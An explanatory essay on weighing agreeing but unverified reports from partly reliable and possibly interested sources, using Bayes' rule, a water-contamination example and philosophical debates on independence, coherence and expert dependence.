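# Acting on agreeing but unverified reports from partly reliable sources under time pressure

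## What is the problem, and what is needed to follow it?

People often have to make decisions based on what others tell them before they can find out whether it is true. Jurors hear witnesses, doctors read test results and engineers rely on sensors. Companies and governments that weigh the risks of artificial intelligence consult outside evaluators and forecasters. None of these sources is right every time. In *Modeling Partially Reliable Information Sources*, Haenni and Hartmann (2005) call the general task of combining such reports "the problem of partially reliable information sources".

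The problem is hardest when the reports agree, nobody can verify them before the decision is due, and each source is sometimes wrong and wants something that the decision could bring about.

Agreement between sources is some evidence that a claim is true, because people who look into a true claim ought to describe it alike. But sources will also agree if they repeat the same rumour or stand to gain from the same decision, and the decision-maker cannot tell from the agreement alone which explanation is correct.

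A report is a statement or estimate that a source gives to a decision-maker. It is unverified until someone checks it without relying on the sources, so asking a source to repeat the claim or swear to it does not verify it.

### The water-supply example

An official has 48 hours to decide whether to shut off a town's water. Three sources report that the supply is contaminated: a rival supplier, a campaign group, and a contractor the town pays per test. A laboratory is analysing a sample, and its result would settle the question, but the analysis takes five days.

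Before any reports arrived, the official put the probability of contamination at 10%. This is the prior probability, and it might rest on the supply's record in earlier years. The official also estimates that each source reports contamination with probability 0.8 if it is present and 0.2 if it is not.

The deadline limits what the official can know. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, discusses laypeople who must decide which expert to believe, and assumes that time, cost or ability will keep them from becoming experts before they have to judge. Much of what an expert tells them is what Goldman calls esoteric, meaning that it belongs to the field of expertise and a layperson cannot tell from personal knowledge whether it is true. The contractor's bacterial count is esoteric for the official, unlike the contractor's claim to have visited the pumping station on Monday, which somebody at the gate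 may be able to confirm.

Goldman similarly points out that a juror cannot go back and watch the crime, but can sometimes learn whether a witness was at the scene and how well that witness sees. Such enquiries help the juror judge how far to trust the witness, though the claim about the crime stays unverified. The official may have time for similar enquiries even though the laboratory is too slow.

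The two rates, 0.8 and 0.2, make the three sources partly reliable in an exact sense. Here *p* is the probability that a source reports the claim if it is true, and *q* is the probability that it reports the claim if it is false. For a source to be partly reliable, Bovens and Hartmann (2003), in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, require that *p* is greater than *q* and *q* is greater than zero. If *q* were zero, the source would never report the claim when it was false, so a single report would make the claim certain. If *p* and *q* were equal, the source's reports would be worthless, however many came in.

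Bovens and Hartmann observe that even a consistent liar, with *p* at zero and *q* at one, is very informative to anyone who knows its rates, because they can believe the opposite of what it reports. However, Haenni and Hartmann stress that a model of a source represents what somebody knows about it, which may differ from how the source really behaves. The 0.8 and 0.2 in the example are the official's figures, and we take them as correct for now.

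### Bayes' rule in odds form

We can work out how far one report should move the official's probability from 10% using Bayes' rule, which is a formula for revising a probability given new evidence. The rule has several equivalent forms, and the one that uses odds is the easiest to work out by hand.

The odds of a claim, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) defines them, are its probability divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 10% therefore means odds of 0.1 to 0.9, or 1 to 9. The second ingredient is the likelihood ratio: how many times more probable the report is if the claim is true than if it is false. For the official's sources that is 0.8 divided by 0.2, which is 4. Bayes' rule then needs one multiplication:

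odds after the report = odds before the report × likelihood ratio

Suppose only the rival supplier has reported so far. Multiplying the odds of 1 to 9 by 4 gives odds of 4 to 9. The corresponding probability is the first number divided by the sum of the two, 4 / (4 + 9), or about 0.31. This one report has raised the probability of contamination from 10% to 31%.

Counting cases gives the same answer and may be more convincing. Of 1,000 towns in the official's position, 100 would have contaminated water, and the supplier would report it in 80 of them. The other 900 would have clean water, but the supplier would raise a false alarm in a fifth of them, which is 180. So 260 towns would receive a report of contamination, and the report would be true in 80 of them, or about 31%.

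A report from a source that is right 80% of the time can have less than an 80% chance of being true, because that chance also depends on how likely the claim was before the report. *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments* (Bar-Hillel, 1977) works through an example. A cab causes an accident at night and drives off. Of the city's cabs, 85% are blue and 15% are green. A witness says the cab was green, and a court's tests show that in such light the witness identifies either colour correctly about 80% of the time. The prior odds of green are 15 to 85. Multiplying them by 4 (the ratio of 80% to 20%) gives 12 to 17, a probability of about 41%. Many people expect a higher figure because they take the witness's accuracy as the probability that the report is true.

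So many of the city's cabs are blue that the cab was more likely blue than green, even though a fairly good witness called it green. If the witness looked at cabs picked at random from the city, 12% would be green cabs correctly called green, and 17% would be blue cabs mistaken for green. The 80% is how often the witness correctly identifies a cab of known colour, but the court wants to know how often a cab that the witness calls green is green, which also depends on the mix of cabs. The two figures are equal if the prior odds are even, because 1 to 1 times 4 is 4 to 1, or 80%, but the official's prior odds are much lower.

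The likelihood ratio also depends on both rates, which is easy to forget when a source has a good record of catching real problems. If the campaign group had warned of contamination in 80% of the cases where it was present, but also in 80% of the cases where the water was clean, the ratio would be 1 and its warnings would not change the odds. A source that reported only 20% of real contaminations but raised false alarms in just 5% of the cases where the water was clean would have a ratio of 4. Its silence would be only weak evidence that the water was clean, but a report from it would shift the odds as much as a report from one of the official's three sources.

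At a 31% chance of contamination, the water is still more likely clean than not. That alone is not enough reason for the official to leave it running, because drinking contaminated water may do far more harm than two or three days with the supply shut off.

### Independence

The official has three reports, and using the rule more than once requires an assumption about how they are related. If the sources are independent, each additional report multiplies the odds, and confidence can rise quickly.

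Take two witnesses to a road accident. They are strangers, they stand on opposite corners of a junction, and each tells the police that the car went through a red light. Their reports are clearly connected in one way, since both depend on the colour of the light. Independence means that they have no other connection. Once the truth is fixed, one witness's report tells the police nothing about what the other will say:

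P(second report | truth, first report) = P(second report | truth)

Here P stands for probability, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation has to hold both when the claim is true and when it is false.

In the water example, the two sources are independent only once the truth is fixed. Before anyone has reported, the chance that the campaign group will report contamination is 26%, the share of the 1,000 towns in which a source of this kind does so. After the rival supplier's report, that chance rises to 38%, but only because the report makes contamination more likely. If the official already knew whether the water was contaminated, the supplier's report would make no difference to the chance that the campaign group reports contamination, which would be 80% if the water was contaminated and 20% if it was clean.

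Two witnesses to an accident at a junction may not be independent, even though they are different people. The second may have been looking at a phone and learned about the red light from the first. They may have talked it over while they waited for the police. Or they may never have spoken, but both were facing a low sun that made an amber light look red. In that last case both are honest and both saw the accident, but if one is wrong about the light, the other probably is too.

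Bovens and Hartmann illustrate the point with a detective story. One source says that the murderer wore a butler's jacket, another that the weapon was a kitchen knife, and a third that the butler was having an affair with the victim's wife. The reports fit together well, but that should impress nobody if the three sources put the story together between them, or if all three saw only the jacket and two of them inferred the knife and the affair and reported those instead. For Bovens and Hartmann, independent sources gather their information only by observing the facts they report on.

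Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four notions of independence between opinions and argue that the right one depends on circumstances, such as whether people perceive the same evidence. The official faces a simpler practical question, which is whether the reports have a common origin. A supplier, a campaign group and a contractor are separate organisations, but they may all be repeating what one worried engineer told them, in which case their agreement is much weaker evidence.

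### Competence, honesty and interests

A source can mislead because it doesn't know the truth, or because it knows the truth and reports something else. Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) write in *Epistemic Vigilance* that a reliable informant must therefore be competent, meaning that they have genuine information, and benevolent, meaning that they intend to share it. Someone can meet both conditions on one topic or with one audience but not another. Their example is Joan, whose word on Japanese prints is usually good but deserves more caution if she is selling the print under discussion.

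Haenni and Hartmann build the same distinction into their models. Their "indicator" works like a medical test, which produces false positives at one rate and misses real cases at another. Their "occasional liar" always knows the truth but reports it only some of the time. An occasional liar who reports truthfully with probability 0.8 has the same rates as the official's sources, 0.8 and 0.2. So for a single report, given the same prior probability, the official arrives at 31% whether the contractor has a poor test kit or sometimes lies.

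What the official should ask about depends on whether the risk is a faulty test or a dishonest contractor, since a better kit would help only with the faulty test. The model of a liar who is equally likely to lie in either direction also fits the contractor poorly. The contractor earns more with every extra test and so has a reason to invent contamination and hardly any reason to hide it, which means dishonesty would show up mainly as false alarms.

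None of the three sources need be dishonest. Sperber and colleagues remark that other people's interests often overlap with our own but rarely coincide exactly, which describes most advisers fairly well. A source has partly aligned interests if it wants some of what the decision-maker wants but gains from moving the decision in its own direction. Like the official, the campaign group wants people to have safe water, but a closure would also bring it attention and members. The rival supplier would not want to be caught starting a false panic, but it would sell more water if the town's supply were off.

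In *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, Guerrero (2016) uses the term "strategic expertise contexts" for situations where an expert knows more than the listener, both know this, and their interests diverge enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. Guerrero adds that the expert need not be deceiving anyone. But the listener has to take the possibility seriously, and their ignorance makes it hard to rule out, because independent confirmation from a non-expert may be hard to get.

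The official's 0.2 includes both honest mistakes and mistakes that suit the source. Combining them does no harm when there is only one report. With three reports, it matters whether the false alarms come from unrelated faults or from a wish that all three sources share, and here each source would be better off if the official shut the water down.

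## How much should agreement between independent sources raise confidence?

If the official's three sources are independent, each report multiplies the odds of contamination by 4. The first report took the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. The second raises them to 16 to 9, or 64%, and the third to 64 to 9, or 88%.

All three sources would report contamination in about 51 of the 100 towns with contaminated water (100 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) and in about 7 of the 900 towns with clean water (900 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Each extra agreeing report raises confidence because four fifths of the contaminated towns remain in the count, but only one fifth of the clean ones do.

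Bovens and Hartmann, in *Coherence, Belief Expansion and Bayesian Networks*, give a general formula for *n* independent and equally reliable sources that all report the same thing:

probability after *n* reports = *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *x*ⁿ)

Here *h* is the prior probability and *x* is *q* divided by *p*, the inverse of the likelihood ratio. Setting *h* to 0.1 and *x* to 1/4 gives the official's figures. The prior still matters a good deal after three reports. If the official had started with a prior of 1 in 1,000, the same three reports would have raised the probability to only 6%.

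The official should also count denials. The official's sources deny contamination in 20% of the cases where it is present and 80% of the cases where it is not, so each denial divides the odds by 4 and cancels one report of contamination. Haenni and Hartmann's formula for mixed reports gives the same result. A fourth source that tested and found nothing would lower the official's confidence from 88% to 64%, and three such sources would lower it back to 10%. The official should therefore ask who else tested the water before relying on three sources that agree.

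### Agreement on a specific answer

Sources that know nothing will often agree by chance on a yes-or-no question, but chance is a much worse explanation when they pick the same answer out of many. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, compares two witnesses who both name Steve as the robber with two who both say the robber was Steve, Martin or David. Each pair agrees completely, but the agreement on Steve alone is more striking.

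Suppose the sources are much weaker than the official's. Each knows the answer with probability 0.2 and otherwise guesses, with all possible answers equally likely. On a yes-or-no question, if the answer is yes, a source says yes with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. If the answer is no, it says yes only when it guesses wrongly, with probability 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The likelihood ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. With even prior odds, one report of yes raises the odds from 1:1 to 1.5:1, or 60%, and a second raises them to 2.25:1, or 69%.

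Now suppose the official knows that exactly one of 100 equally likely wells is contaminated, and asks each source which one it is. A source names the contaminated well with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.208, and any particular clean well with probability 0.8 × 0.01, or 0.008. The likelihood ratio is now 26. When one source names a well, the odds that it is contaminated rise from 1:99 to 26:99, a probability of 21%. If a second source names the same well, the odds rise to 676:99, a probability of 87%.

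Counting the outcomes for 10,000 pairs of such sources shows why. Both sources know the answer in 400 pairs, and those pairs always agree. In 3,200 pairs one source knows and the other guesses, and the guess matches in 32 of them. In the other 6,400 both guess, and they pick the same well in 64, almost always a wrong one. So 496 pairs agree, and about 433 of them are right. On the yes-or-no question, half of the guesses match, so 5,200 pairs agree, but only 3,600 of them are right.

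The agreed answer about the wells ends up more probable than the agreed "yes", although its starting probability was 1% rather than 50%. *Testimony* (2003), a chapter in Bovens and Hartmann's book *Bayesian Epistemology*, calls this "too-odd-not-to-be-true" reasoning, in which an implausible report from several independent witnesses may inspire more confidence than a plausible one.

However, this only works if sources that don't know the answer spread their guesses widely. Suppose one well stands next to an old tannery, and these sources name it half the time. If its prior probability is still 1%, two reports naming it raise that to only about 2%. Roche makes a similar point about liars in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*. If they all have a strong reason to accuse the same person, we should expect them to agree, even if they never spoke to each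 other and could have accused many others.

### Can worthless reports add up?

In 1946 the philosopher C. I. Lewis imagined several rather unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. He held that their agreement can make the story highly probable, even if it was improbable beforehand and each witness adds little (Poston 2021, *Coherence & Confirmation*). For example, ten independent reports, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5, together multiply the odds by about 58, nearly as much as the official's three reports do.

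Lewis required every report to have some credibility of its own, but he thought the amount hardly mattered, because more agreement could make up for less credibility. That is fair if there are always more witnesses to ask. The official has only three, and three reports with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would raise the probability of contamination from 10% to just 27%.

Laurence BonJour (1985) argued, against Lewis, that witnesses need no initial credibility because, if they are independent, enough agreement will leave truth-telling as the only available explanation. He was defending coherentism, the view that a belief is justified by its fit with a person's other beliefs.

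Michael Huemer proved in 1997 that agreement between independent reports cannot raise the probability of a claim if the reports have "no credibility" in the sense that each one alone leaves that probability unchanged. Such a report has a likelihood ratio of 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing. Olsson extends the result to reports that differ but fit together, such as when one witness says that Robert has a gun and another says that he is a professional criminal.

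Many people find this hard to accept. Roche describes a crime with ten equally likely suspects, where each witness is as likely to be a liar as a truth-teller, and all of them independently accuse Smith. Independent liars would tend to accuse different people, so the agreement does count against Smith. But these witnesses are not worthless in Huemer's sense, because even one accusation is evidence. If Smith is guilty, a witness accuses Smith with probability 0.5. If Smith is innocent, a witness accuses Smith only by lying, with probability 1/18 if lies fall evenly on the nine innocent suspects. The likelihood ratio is 9, so a single accusation raises the probability of Smith's guilt from 10% to 50%.

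A worthless witness in this case would have to be nine times more likely to lie than to tell the truth. Roche quotes Tomoji Shogenji's explanation of why agreement between such witnesses should not raise confidence. Many liars are very unlikely to pick the same name, but that many witnesses of this kind are just as unlikely to all be truthful.

Roche suspects that BonJour used "no credibility" in a different sense, to mean that after one report the claim is no more likely to be true than false. The half-and-half witnesses have no credibility by that standard, but if two of them agreed, the probability of Smith's guilt would rise to 90%. If witnesses lie four times in five, one accusation leaves the probability of his guilt at 20%, but five that agree raise it to 86%. On this reading, BonJour and Huemer are both right. The official's sources also have no credibility in this sense, since a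 single report leaves contamination less likely than not, but their agreement can still raise its probability.

Roche also thinks that coherentism survives Huemer's proof. Coherentists deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs, but they can accept that someone's holding a belief is sometimes evidence that it is true. Roche adapts BonJour's example of Norman, who is reliably clairvoyant but has no evidence of it. Anyone who knows about Norman's power can treat his belief that the President is in New York as evidence that the President is there, but Norman can't, so coherentists would say his belief is unjustified.

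In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, Huemer (2011) withdrew part of the original objection. The proof had assumed fully independent witnesses in order to rule out copying, but a weaker condition would do that. Suppose two witnesses each make a claim half the time, whether or not it is true, but they match (both make it or neither does) 80% of the time when it is true and 20% when it is false. Either report alone gives no evidence about the claim. But if the claim starts out 50% likely, it becomes 80% likely when both witnesses make it. It also becomes 80% likely when neither does, which is hard to believe of real witnesses.

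Huemer solved this by redefining a worthless report as one that leaves the probability unchanged when the other witness does not back it up. The official's sources fit this definition, because one report and one denial leave the probability of contamination at 10%. Two reports raise it to 64%. Huemer still finds coherentism implausible, though no longer because of probability theory alone.

Poston defends BonJour with a family story. Poston noticed an odd shadow in a toddler's bedroom. A day later the toddler said something like "snake", and a few days after that a six-year-old said it too while playing. The children often pretended to see animals, so Poston gave these events no weight until the last one, when they seemed to fit together. A search turned up a snake. Poston argues that agreement can show people that reports they had treated as noise were evidence all along. Ordinary Bayesian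 updating can't model this, because under it a person can never revise something they hold with complete certainty.

Critics have told Poston that an ideal reasoner might have become very slightly more confident with each remark, and this seems the simpler explanation. Even a tiny amount of initial trust can let agreement raise confidence a lot. Poston sets out a model of Olsson's in which two witnesses either both know the culprit or both name suspects at random. With 100 suspects and a 1% chance that the witnesses know, one accusation raises the probability of guilt from 1% to 2%, and a second accusation of the same person raises it to 51%. Much of that increase comes from assuming that the witnesses are either both reliable or both not. If each had a separate 1% chance of knowing, two accusations would raise the probability only to 4%.

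### When reliability is unknown

The official has so far used fixed rates for each source, but may also want to use the reports to judge how reliable the sources are. Bovens and Hartmann, in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, model a source that is either fully reliable or a randomizer, and the observer doesn't know which. A reliable source reports the claim exactly when it is true. A randomizer reports it with a fixed probability, whether or not it is true.

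Suppose each source has a 60% chance of being reliable, and a randomizer reports contamination half the time. A source then reports contamination with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8 if it is present, and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 if it is not. Those are the official's original rates, so the probability of contamination rises as before. But formulas that Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, set out for this model also let the official track trust in the first source:

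| Agreeing reports | Probability of contamination | Probability that the first source is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 60% |
| 1 | 31% | 23% |
| 2 | 64% | 48% |
| 3 | 88% | 66% |

The first report lowers trust in its source because contamination is rare. A reliable source would report it in only 10% of towns, while a randomizer would report it in half of them. Of the 260 towns in 1,000 that receive a report, only 60 receive it from a reliable source. All 60 of those reports are true, as are 20 of the 200 from randomizers, so the probability of contamination still rises to 31%.

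Agreement from other sources raises both the probability of contamination and the probability that the source that first reported it is reliable. In this example, trust in that first source could never go above 75%, however many others agreed, because sources that answer at random also report contamination in half of the towns that have it.

The 31% already accounts for the fall in trust, so the official should not lower confidence in the claim again for that reason. Merdes and colleagues describe a related mistake when one source reports repeatedly. If the listener revises belief and trust after each report and then uses both figures as new starting points, the result can depend on the order of the reports. The correct calculation starts from the original figures and takes all the reports together.

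Bovens and Hartmann also ask whether it is better to repeat a test with the same instrument or to use a new one. A new instrument is often better, but not if a faulty one would rarely give the observed result. Suppose a test kit has a 0.2 probability of working, and a faulty kit picks one of 100 wells at random each time. If the same kit picks the same well twice, the probability that it is the right well is 96%, compared with 87% if two separate kits pick it. This assumes that a faulty kit makes a new random choice each time, so it gives no reason to trust a person more for repeating a guess.

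A second positive result can lower confidence in a hypothesis. Bovens and Hartmann find that this may happen when one doubtful instrument tests two different consequences of the hypothesis. The instrument must be prone to positive results when faulty, and the consequences must be unlikely even if the hypothesis is true, so that two positives mainly suggest a faulty instrument.

The recovery of trust from 23% to 66% deserves some caution, because nobody has checked any source against a known outcome. The official is using the same reports to judge both the claim and the sources. The model also doesn't allow for a source that is consistently wrong. Olsson's alternative does, but Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model fully solves the problem of learning from sources of unknown quality.

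### When an improbable claim should lower trust

Witnesses can report something improbable without losing credibility. McGrew (2025), in *Low Prior Probability and Witness Reliability*, argues that they lose none if the claim is improbable only because it is specific, as when somebody reports the result of a fair lottery.

The wells example shows why. Before any reports come in, a source that knows the answer and a source that guesses are each 1% likely to name well 37. Hearing "well 37" from one source therefore leaves the probability that it knows at 20%. If a second source also names well 37, the probability that the first source knows rises to 84%. In the table above, by contrast, a randomizer was five times as likely as a reliable source to report contamination, so such a report lowered the probability that its source was reliable.

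McGrew adds that testimony can still strongly support a claim even when the witness loses credibility, and that an independent witness who agrees can "give back" some of the first one's lost credibility. The table shows both effects.

A witness who tells many improbable stories is less credible than one who tells a single improbable story. In *Tall Tales and Testimony to the Miraculous*, McGrew discusses the philosopher Robert Fogelin's example of Henry, who tells one story after another about meeting celebrities. Fogelin used Henry to argue that improbability alone can make testimony unbelievable. McGrew replies that Henry loses credibility because the meetings, if they happened, were independent of each other, so the whole series is about as believable as one person winning the lottery several times. By the same reasoning, the official should be more suspicious of a contractor who reports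 a different rare contaminant every month than of one who has reported a rare contaminant once.

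## What happens when the sources are not independent?

The official's 88% holds only if the three sources make unrelated errors. If their errors are related, three agreeing reports are weaker evidence than three independent ones, and sometimes no stronger than a single report.

### How reports come to depend on each other

Sources may share evidence. The supplier, the campaign group and the contractor might all have read the same laboratory sheet from last month and drawn honest conclusions from it. If the sheet is wrong, they will probably all be wrong.

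A source that copies another does not look at any evidence itself. For example, the campaign group might have heard about the contamination from the supplier and passed it on.

Sources who have never spoken can still make the same mistakes if they share a background, such as the same training or equipment. For example, two engineers who both learned to treat cloudy water as a sign of bacteria will raise the same false alarm over harmless silt.

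In circular reporting, a claim returns to the person who started it and looks like confirmation. Suppose the contractor mentions a suspicion to the campaign group, the group publishes it without naming the contractor, and the contractor then cites the publication as support. The official sees two sources that agree, but both are repeating the contractor's original suspicion. Details make such loops easier to spot. In an example from *The problem of dependency* (Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado, 2025), several neighbours report a bear. The listener can tell that there was one sighting if each neighbour says that John saw it on Tuesday at 10pm, but not if each says only that someone saw a bear.

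Pilditch and colleagues note that shared evidence, conferring and shared backgrounds can all produce the same pattern of agreement, but affect the strength of the evidence differently. A second report can add nothing if it was copied, but usually adds something if it was based on the same evidence as the first. In another of their examples, two friends predict a storm that was 50% likely beforehand. Weather forecasts are right 80% of the time, and each friend passes a forecast on correctly 80% of the time. One friend's report raises the probability of a storm to 68%. If the second friend agrees after hearing a separate forecast, it rises to 82%. If both heard the same forecast, it still rises to 76%, because the second friend's agreement makes it more likely that the first reported the forecast correctly.

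### Does a follower add anything?

Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Someone who already knows the guru's opinion learns nothing from hearing it repeated by one follower or a thousand, even though the followers, who always give the same answers as the guru, are exactly as reliable.

Bayes' rule shows why. Once the official has heard one report, a second report multiplies the odds by this ratio:

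P(second report | claim true, first report) / P(second report | claim false, first report)

If two of the official's sources are independent, the ratio is 0.8/0.2, or 4. A source that always repeats the first source's report does so whether or not the report is true, so the ratio is 1/1 and the odds don't change.

A follower who repeats only 40% of the first source's reports also adds nothing, provided they repeat true and false reports at the same rate. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector".

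A second source's agreement adds evidence only if that source is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. The source could reach its conclusion separately, as a second eyewitness does, or it could examine the first source's reasons and reject bad ones. Suppose the contractor checks the supplier's test results, always endorses a correct alarm and catches half of the false ones. The contractor's agreement then has a likelihood ratio of 1/0.5, or 2, and raises the probability of contamination from 31% to 47%. An independent report would have raised it to 64%.

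Goldman concludes that a layperson should not side with the larger group of experts just because it is larger. A smaller group may be more reliable, and its members may depend less on each other. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that people could treat experts as independent until they have evidence otherwise. Goldman rejects this default because people in the same field often share influences.

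Coady (2007) replies in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about followers is not true in general, and gives a qualified defence of giving weight to how many people agree. Alves and Posselt set out the reply in detail in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*. People who repeat a weather forecast may know little about the weather but be good at choosing forecasters. If sensible people who know a forecaster's record rely on that forecaster, a stranger has some reason to do so too.

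We can calculate this using the model from the previous section, in which a source is either fully reliable or reports at random. The supplier reports contamination in 260 towns. It is reliable in 60 of them, all of which are contaminated, and reports at random in the other 200, of which 20 are contaminated. Suppose a former colleague, who has never tested the water but knows the supplier's engineers, repeats the report in 80% of the towns where the supplier is reliable and 40% of those where it is not. The colleague then repeats it in 128 towns, and the water is contaminated in 56 of them, or 44%.

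So Coady is right that someone who defers completely can still add to the evidence. But this is consistent with Goldman's ratio. The colleague does discriminate between the supplier's true and false reports, repeating 70% of the true ones and 40% of the false ones, although only by judging the engineers.

Jennifer Lackey (2013) argues more broadly against the idea that dependent opinions add nothing. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, illustrates that idea with a logic exam. Anna gives one answer and Beth gives another, which Chad copies. A student who wants to copy the best answer seems to have no reason to prefer the one that two people gave. Lackey replies that the case leaves out how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's answer, or at least considered whether she was good at logic, his agreement is worth something. If he copied blindly, she argues, his opinion is worthless because he was not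 thinking rationally, and no special rule about dependence is needed to explain why.

Barnett answers with a case in which everyone is rational and nobody copies. Millions of people judge the sex of chickens by how they strut, a method that is 90% reliable and that nobody misapplies. Dawn uses head movements, which are also 90% reliable. Dawn says one chicken is female, and everyone else says it is male. Even if the millions discovered their method separately, their verdict is no stronger evidence than Dawn's, because anyone who knew the method they shared could have predicted that they would all agree.

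Barnett therefore proposes that an opinion adds nothing if we could have predicted it with certainty from the other opinion. This also deals with Lackey's careful copier. If the student does not know whether Chad trusted Beth, Chad's agreement is informative because it suggests that he did. If the student already knows that Chad checked Beth's record and approved of it, that approval counts in Beth's favour, but Chad's answer adds nothing further, because the approval would count just as much if he had fallen ill and missed the exam.

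An unpredictable opinion can still be useless. In another of Barnett's cases, Chad rolls a die and copies Beth's answer unless he rolls a six, in which case he writes the opposite. Nobody can be sure what he will write, but when he agrees with Beth, the student learns only that he did not roll a six. Goldman's ratio covers this case too, since Chad agrees with Beth five times in six whether she is right or wrong.

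For the official, the question to ask about the contractor is whether it would have disagreed if the supplier had raised a false alarm.

### The effective number of sources

Most real sources are only partly independent of each other. For sources that give numerical estimates, such as a bacterial count, *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) calculates how many independent sources would provide as much information as a dependent group.

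Suppose there are *k* sources. Their errors are normally distributed with the same variance, σ², and every pair has the same error correlation, ρ. The variance measures how widely the errors spread, so a smaller variance means a more precise estimate. Averaging *n* independent estimates reduces it to σ²/*n*. Averaging the *k* correlated estimates reduces it less:

variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) / *k*

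Setting the two variances equal and solving for *n* gives the effective number of sources:

effective number = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

Three sources with an error correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.5), or 1.5, independent sources. As the number of sources *k* grows, the effective number approaches but never reaches 1/ρ, where ρ is the error correlation.

| Error correlation | 3 sources | 10 sources | Ceiling |
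|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 |

When sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a hundred sources are worth less than two independent ones. Finding one source with different errors is usually better than adding many more of the same kind.

Experts' judgments can be highly correlated. Broomell and Budescu's *Why Are Experts Correlated?* describes a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast how many advertising pages it would sell. The average correlation between their forecasts was 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports forecasting.

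If the errors of the 13 forecasters were correlated at 0.60, their effective number would be 1.6. However, forecasters' judgments can be correlated even when their errors are not. Two excellent forecasters will agree closely because both are close to the truth. The official cannot measure the error correlation before the deadline, because that requires comparing the forecasts with what happened.

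Broomell and Budescu also modelled where these correlations come from. In their model, each expert combines several cues, such as test results, with some random error. Experts agree more if they weight the cues alike, but the correlation between the cues matters most, so two experts who rely on different cues may still agree closely. If heavy rain makes a town's water both cloudy and smelly, an expert who looks at it and another who smells it are likely to raise a false alarm on the same day. Random error lowers the correlation, so a low correlation can come from careless experts as well as independent ones.

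The formula is exact only for numerical estimates under the assumptions above. For yes-or-no reports, raising the likelihood ratio to the power of the effective number gives a rough guide. With an error correlation of 0.5, the official's three reports would multiply the odds by 4 to the power 1.5, which is 8, and the probability of contamination would be 47%. But the official has no good way to estimate the correlation, and can more easily judge how likely it is that all three reports came from the same place.

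### The water supply with a possible common origin

Suppose the official thinks there is a 50% chance that all three sources are faithfully repeating what one engineer told them, and that otherwise they are independent, as before. The engineer has the same rates as each source, 0.8 and 0.2. The chance of a common origin is the same whether or not the water is contaminated.

If the water is contaminated, the probability that all three report it is:

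0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8³ = 0.4 + 0.256 = 0.656

If the water is clean, the probability is:

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2³ = 0.1 + 0.004 = 0.104

The likelihood ratio of the three reports together is 0.656/0.104, or about 6.3. It would be 64 if the sources were known to be independent. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by 6.3 gives 6.3 to 9, which is a probability of 41%.

Counting 1,000 towns gives the same result, and also shows what the agreement implies about the sources:

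| | Contaminated, all three report it | Clean, all three report contamination | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common origin (500 towns) | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| Independent (500 towns) | 25.6 | 3.6 | 29.2 |
| Total | 65.6 | 93.6 | 159.2 |

All three sources agree in 159.2 towns. The water is contaminated in 65.6 of these towns (41%), and the sources have a common origin in 130 of them (82%). Agreement raises the probability of a common origin from 50% to 82%, because sources that repeat one person always agree and independent sources often don't.

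If the sources certainly share a common origin, the answer is 31%, and if they are certainly independent, it is 88%. When we don't know which is true, the answer is 41%, an average that gives the first case a weight of 82% and the second 18%. The common origin gets more weight because the sources' agreement makes it more likely. A simple average ignores this and gives 59%.

Even a slight suspicion that the reports share an origin greatly changes the probability of contamination. If the official had put the chance of a common origin at only 10%, that probability would be 69%.

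### Where these tools run into trouble

Dependence can sometimes strengthen evidence. If one test kit reads too high in warm weather and another reads too low, their errors are negatively correlated and partly cancel out. With a correlation of −0.5, two sources are equivalent to four independent ones under the formula.

Varied evidence is sometimes weaker than repeated evidence from one source, contrary to what philosophers call the variety-of-evidence thesis. The comparison of one test kit with two in the previous section is a counterexample, and the same thing can happen with a yes-or-no test. Suppose a kit has a 20% chance of working, and a broken kit shows contamination at random one time in five. If the probability of contamination starts at 10%, one positive result from each of two kits raises it to 36%, while two positive results from the same kit raise it to 45%.

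Pilditch and colleagues describe two opposing effects. Separate devices are less likely to share a fault, but a repeated positive result from one device is evidence that the device works. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the devices seemed at first and how they fail. If a broken kit sticks on its first answer, the second positive adds nothing and the probability is only 20%.

Simple rules for counting witnesses err in both directions. Pilditch and colleagues discuss one from the theory of argument, which says that several independent arguments for a claim are only as strong as the strongest of them. Under that rule, adding thousands of independent witnesses who are only slightly less reliable than the first would not strengthen the claim at all.

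The standard tool for such problems is a Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows between things that influence each other and a table of probabilities for each. A computer can use it to work out how a new report should change the other probabilities. The network can account for two friends having heard the same forecast, but Pilditch and colleagues argue that it fails once sources also talk to each other. In their example, the listener hears only from Danny, who has spoken to both friends.

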